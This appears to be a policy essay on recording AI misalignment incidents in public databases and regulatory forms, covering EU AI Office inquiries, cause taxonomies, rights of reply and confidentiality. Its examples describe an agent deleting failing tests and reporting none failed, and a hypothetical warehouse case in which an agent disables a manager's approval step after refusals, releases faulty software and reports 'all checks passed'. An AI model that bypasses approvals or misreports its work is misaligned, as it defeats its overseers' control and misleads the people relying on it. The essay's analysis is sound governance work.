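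OpenAI and Anthropic had also handed over documents voluntarily. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests. Constantin (2026) summarises the Euronews report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

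The Commission can ask these questions about safeguards regardless of whether the models were misaligned or malfunctioning. The AI Office does not need to establish first that a serious incident occurred. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand documents from any provider of a general-purpose model, and that incomplete or misleading answers can lead to fines. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the office prefers to hold what it calls "technical compliance dialogues" before using its formal powers.

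In early December, the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the investigations could open that month or slip to January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected organisations based in the EU. In the published accounts, the inquiry stems from incidents the companies had disclosed, and no database plays a part in it.

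The main legal dispute in Europe is about where the incidents happened, because the AI Act exempts research and lawyers have questioned whether it can cover events during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI's position may be harder to defend for GPT-5.6 Sol than for its unreleased model, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already available to customers and the Act's testing exemption applies before a model reaches the market. A misalignment label would not settle these questions. It might help show that a developer had overlooked a known risk, but the developer's own risk assessments would be better evidence.

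These inquiries provide little information about less famous incidents. A database would help officials more in finding a pattern across 40 incidents, each too minor for a newspaper to cover. They would need consistent cause labels to do that, which AIID lacks even for the best-known cases.

### Whether regulators borrow the categories

Regulators could also adopt a database's categories for their own forms. So far, databases have mostly taken categories from regulation instead. MIT's pilot, for example, used the AI Act's risk levels.

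New York has the clearest opportunity to change its reporting rules. The New York State Senate gave the new AI office power to consider additional reporting requirements, including information about what happens after a critical safety incident. The office could use this power to ask for the cause of an incident, and a taxonomy that researchers already use would be a natural starting point. From 2028, the office must also recommend any updates it thinks the law needs.

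California's law is less flexible on this point. The state's technology department has to review several definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "large frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". Legislators would probably have to amend the law to replace the deception clause with something closer to MIT's 7.1.

A regulator that adopted a public category would also take on the errors people and software make when applying it. The OECD's monitor attributed Anthropic's incidents to malfunction after the company had named alignment problems. If a regulator copied that label, it could make the label look official, and the monitor's software might then cite the regulator as confirmation, as it did with Alabama.

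## Recording rules that change the incentives

The people who run a database choose its categories, but they also decide how much evidence a misalignment label needs, who signs it, whether the company can respond and which reports stay confidential. Some of these choices could give developers less to lose by being candid, while keeping the information about misalignment. Nobody has tested them on misalignment labels. The evidence comes mostly from hospitals, medical devices and transport, so applying it to AI developers is an inference.

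### Describing the behaviour before explaining it

An editor can record what an agent did in one field and what it was trying to achieve in another. A command log is enough to support "The agent deleted 14 failing tests, then reported that no tests had failed." "The agent was trying to make its work look finished" is an inference about its goal, so it belongs in the second field, which can stay empty until someone has better evidence.

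The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) already sets separate deadlines for describing an incident and analyzing its cause. If a signatory's model is involved in a serious cyberattack, the company has five days from learning of this to send an initial report covering the chain of events and the harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks. The root cause analysis can wait for the final report, which is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution.

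Critics of hype should like this arrangement because readers can learn what happened without accepting a claim about a machine's goals. It also suits a developer that is willing to report an event but not ready to diagnose it. People who worry about underclaiming have more reason to object, since the cause field could stay empty permanently. Leaving out the cause is often a developer's easiest option already, and a form that allows it makes the omission look acceptable.

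Signatories to the European Commission's code must state in their reports which information they do not yet have. A public database could do the same by marking an entry "cause not established, developer holds the logs" and including a date for reviewing it.

### Marking how sure the labeller is

The AI Incident Database's Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy shows how an editor could fill in the second field. The taxonomy's page, *GMF*, defines a technical failure as "known" if it almost certainly contributed to the incident and "potential" if it probably did. Annotators attach the passages from the reports that justify each label, and can add comments explaining their reasoning.

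Pittaras and McGregor demonstrate the method in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents* with a case in which Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Press reports mentioned that Facebook used neural networks and that Arabic's many dialects make it hard to translate. The annotator looks up earlier translation incidents in the database, adds what specialists know about languages with little training data, and identifies two causes, limited training data and distributional bias (skewed data). Nobody outside Facebook had inspected the system, but a reader who doubts the conclusion can trace it to particular sentences.

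When expert annotators had covered about 12 per cent of the database, roughly half of their labels were "potential" rather than "known". The taxonomy has no fixed list of tags, so an annotator could add "misalignment" or "reward hacking" at any time. Neither is among the most common technical failures so far. The most frequent "known" failure is poor generalisation, with 68 incidents, and the most frequent "potential" one is a limited dataset, with 26.

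This method helps supporters of a misalignment label because an editor can record a probable case without waiting for proof. But both confidence levels require a cause to be more likely than not. If 20 incidents each have a 40 per cent chance of being misalignment, about 8 of them will be, but an annotator who follows the definitions will label none. If the chance is 60 per cent, the annotator will mark all 20 as potential, although only about 12 are misalignment. A third level for plausible but unconfirmed causes would include the incidents at 40 per cent, but many of those labels would be wrong.

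It is also unclear whether a hedged label would deter disclosure less than a firm one. If "potential misalignment" did half as much damage as a firm label but editors used it twice as often, the expected damage in the disclosure model would be the same, and so would the deterrent effect.

Hedged labels can also understate the evidence. An editor who wants to avoid a complaint can leave a label at "potential" however strong the evidence is, and analysts who count only "known" causes will then miss the case. The risk is greater if the milder category has legal advantages. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, report that when some US states excused companies from reporting thefts of encrypted data, companies also kept quiet about thefts in which the encryption key was taken with the data. Consumer complaints about data breaches fell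 by 13.1 per cent in states that closed this loophole.

An editor could make it harder to justify keeping a "potential" label indefinitely by writing down what evidence would upgrade or remove it. Anthropic took about six weeks to replace its milder account of its July incidents with a detailed alignment assessment, so a review after two or three months would have caught the change.

### Signing the label and printing the reply

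An entry should name whoever applied its cause label and describe the evidence they had seen. A note such as "labelled from press reports, without access to logs" would help journalists judge how far to trust the label, and a developer accused in court of ignoring the label could fairly cite the note in its defence.

The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) calls for incidents to be classified by people with established expertise, using categories that describe incidents "objectively without blaming implicated parties". A misalignment category could meet that standard if its definition referred to behaviour and evidence.

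Medical-device reporting offers a precedent for publishing a developer's response alongside an incident report. According to *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, reports in MAUDE, the FDA's device database, have one text field for the event and another for the manufacturer's comments and follow-up. A right of reply should make developers less afraid of a misalignment label, since they could correct a mistake where readers will see it.

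Some developers will use their replies to shift the blame. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) quotes a glucose-monitor company saying it could not investigate a complaint because the user "refused to troubleshoot" with its representatives. That may well be true, but readers cannot check it. A developer could say the same about a customer's prompt, so the reply should be dated and shown beside the editor's label without replacing it. Editors also need a deadline for replies, or a company could delay an entry by not answering.

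### One incident on two forms

A coarse category can overstate or understate a problem. Babic and colleagues studied 943 MAUDE reports on AI medical devices, of which 857 were categorized as "malfunction" and 2 as "death". The descriptions in both death reports indicated that the device had nothing to do with the death. A single field for misalignment would have similar problems.

A logistics company tells a coding agent to release new warehouse software before midnight. A manager has to approve every release, and the system blocks the agent's first two attempts. The agent then edits a settings file to switch off the approval step, releases the software and reports "all checks passed". The software is faulty, and the warehouse stops for six hours. The company publishes the agent's command log, but only the developer has the model's written reasoning.

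An editor would probably choose "yes" on a form whose only field is "Misalignment: yes or no". A form that uses the three rules above might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the agent did | After two refusals, it switched off the approval step, released the software and reported "all checks passed" |
| Cause: misalignment | Potential. Attached: the log lines showing the refusals and the edit |
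| Cause: excessive permissions | Known. Attached: the log line showing that the agent's account could change the settings |
| Missing evidence | The model's reasoning, which the developer has |
| Labelled by | A named outside editor on 3 March, from the command log |
| Developer's reply | 10 March: "The agent took the deadline to override the approval step. We now block such edits." |

With the single field, the developer can only argue for "no", and its best chance is to release nothing more and blame the customer's deadline. On the longer form, it can accept the description, get the customer's lax permissions on record and dispute one line. It also has an incentive to publish the agent's reasoning if it shows that the agent misunderstood the approval step. If the reasoning shows that the agent understood the step, the developer will presumably keep it private. But the entry states that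 the reasoning exists, so readers are less likely to assume the developer is silent because it doesn't know why the agent acted as it did.

A journalist working from a yes-or-no label would report a warehouse shutdown as the act of a rogue AI if the label is "yes" and as a software glitch if it is "no". The longer form supports a more accurate story, that an agent disabled a safeguard its user had left accessible. A journalist in a hurry could still write "rogue", but an editor or reader could check the claim against the entry.

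A "yes" under misalignment does little to help a state regulator decide whether the developer had to report the incident, because misalignment doesn't always involve deception. The longer entry shows that the false statement misled the customer, not the developer, so the deception clause in the state laws probably doesn't apply. The regulator can also use it to identify which document to request.

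The longer form takes far more work, perhaps an hour of an editor's time compared with a minute for the single field. A database with few editors would do better to use the longer form only for incidents involving agents, where the cause is most often in dispute.

### Counting cases without ranking open developers worst

Suppose developer A discloses 12 incidents itself and outsiders discover 3 more, while developer B discloses none and outsiders discover 6. A chart of totals shows A with 15 and B with 6, so A looks worse and has a reason to disclose less next year. If the database records how each incident became public, it can chart self-disclosed and outsider-discovered incidents separately. A then has half as many outsider-discovered incidents as B and gets visible credit for the 12 it disclosed.

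Data from English hospitals show why the raw totals deserve little trust. Regulators there used the rate of reported safety incidents to help judge how safe a hospital was. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analysed 5.9 million reports from 148 hospital organisations. In the year they examined closely, reporting rates had almost no correlation with death rates (−0.01). They recommend against using reporting rates to assess safety.

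Babic and colleagues found that fewer than five products account for more than 98 per cent of the reports about AI medical devices. They similarly caution that this may be partly because those products' manufacturers are unusually diligent about reporting.

The grouping depends on a fair definition of self-disclosure. A "disclosed by developer" box would put OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face, which came after the victim's, in the same category as Anthropic's report of incidents that two victims had not noticed. The entry should therefore also record whether someone else had disclosed the incident first. Companies might still pad their records with trivial disclosures to look open, and a developer with dangerous products could use its openness to deflect criticism. Showing severity within each group would limit both problems, though it would make the chart harder to read.

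### Why learning and accountability need different databases

These rules suit a public database that names companies. Confidentiality and legal protection suit it less well because they serve a different purpose. Wei and Heim describe incident reporting systems along seven dimensions, and their examples from nine industries suggest the following pairings.

| Dimension | For public accountability | For learning |
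|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Make companies answer for harm | Prevent similar incidents |
| Who reports, and to whom | Companies, users or victims, usually to a regulator | Often staff or companies, to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | The same |
| Level of risk | Mainly serious harm | Near misses and hazards too |
| Enforcement | Often mandatory, with penalties | Usually voluntary |
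| Anonymity | Companies identified to the regulator, outside reporters possibly anonymous | Often confidential |
| Action afterwards | Audits, disclosure or penalties | Analysis and shared lessons |

Wei and Heim found few systems that served both goals, because a company is unlikely to volunteer its mistakes to an agency that might fine it. They suggest a separate system for each goal.

An accountability database needs tight definitions for its cause labels and an outsider to assign them. When a US road-safety regulator made unclear demands for documents about defects, carmakers denied that the defects existed, and one later recalled its cars for the problem the regulator had identified. Prompts and model reasoning are more useful to a learning database, but a developer will share them only if it is not too worried about the consequences.

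AIID is not fully suited to either learning or accountability. Independent databases like it are mostly meant for learning, according to Wei and Heim, but often lack the information that learning requires. AIID also supports accountability by naming companies, but it cannot make them explain anything. Adding confidentiality to its public entries would therefore achieve little, and a second system for private reports makes more sense.

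### Confidential reports and public totals

In a confidential system, the people who receive a report know who sent it but do not tell the public, whereas in an anonymous system even the recipients do not know. Confidentiality is better for misalignment reports because diagnosing the cause usually takes follow-up questions, which nobody can ask an unknown sender.

Brundage and colleagues proposed in 2020 that a neutral third party gather private information under non-disclosure agreements and remove the company's identity, a proposal quoted in a collection of writing on AI incident reporting by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues. In *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, Robusto proposes a voluntary reporting hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that does not regulate companies. Contributors could reveal their names only to the hub's staff.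 The hub would cover discrimination and other harms from the start, whereas McGregor proposes that governments begin with security.

There is modest evidence that confidentiality increases reporting. In Howell's study, hospitals whose staff thought reports were confidential tended to report more (a correlation of 0.17), and those whose staff expected punishment tended to report less (−0.18). Each factor accounts for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the hospitals' ranking. The US railway regulator copied aviation's confidential scheme, but only 23 of 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim expect AI developers to be hard to recruit as well, because they compete fiercely.

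Even if the scheme works, it makes public scrutiny harder. If an official summary announced 14 misalignment reports, up from 6 the year before, outsiders could not tell whether one developer was responsible for 10 of them, or whether the agents had forged approvals or padded a test score. Critics of hype would have particular reason to object, because the public would get an alarming number without the cases needed to check it.

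Publishing a short description of each agent's behaviour would help, though it might identify the company. A confidential report should not delay a public one when someone outside the company has been harmed, because the victim needs to know what happened.

### No-admission clauses and limits on use in court

American medical device manufacturers must report before they can be sure of the cause. Under the rule in eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, they have 30 days to report after receiving information that "reasonably suggests" their device may have caused or contributed to harm. Treating such a report as a confession would be unfair, and under a companion rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Code of Federal Regulations Title 21. Food and Drugs § 21.803.16*, it is "not necessarily an admission" that the device or the company caused the event. The company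 may also deny that the report is an admission.

That protection is fairly weak. The clause doesn't stop a plaintiff from showing the report to a jury. It also concerns whether the device contributed to the event, while a misalignment label suggests that training gave the model a bad tendency. A developer covered by the same wording might still worry that it had admitted to a design defect.

The European Commission's Code of Practice has a similar but broader clause, in which signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". But the clause appears in the introductory recitals, not among the measures that companies commit to, and a voluntary code is unlikely to bind a national court hearing a victim's claim. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, compares the principle to the EU's rules on data breaches, under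 which a notification does not automatically lead to sanctions, and says it remains to be seen whether the principle will hold in practice.

Legislators could go further and keep reports out of court. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery. The survey measured only what doctors expected to do, and doctors who fear for their careers may respond differently from companies with legal departments. Still, the finding fits McGregor's view that fear of lawsuits has kept companies from sharing their incident records.

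A ban on using reports in court could protect negligent developers. Suppose the developer in the warehouse case had filed a protected report in January stating that its agents sometimes switched off approval steps, and had then done nothing about it. The logistics company would lose perhaps its best evidence that the developer knew of the danger.

A narrower rule would protect the report but leave the logs and internal messages open to discovery in lawsuits. Shrishak's 2023 proposal would offer people who report near misses only limited immunity from fines. That immunity need not affect a victim's right to sue.

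Even the narrower rule gives a nervous company a reason to record less, a risk that Wei and Heim also note. Signatories to the EU code must keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but they can still avoid having an awkward diagnosis on file by never making one.
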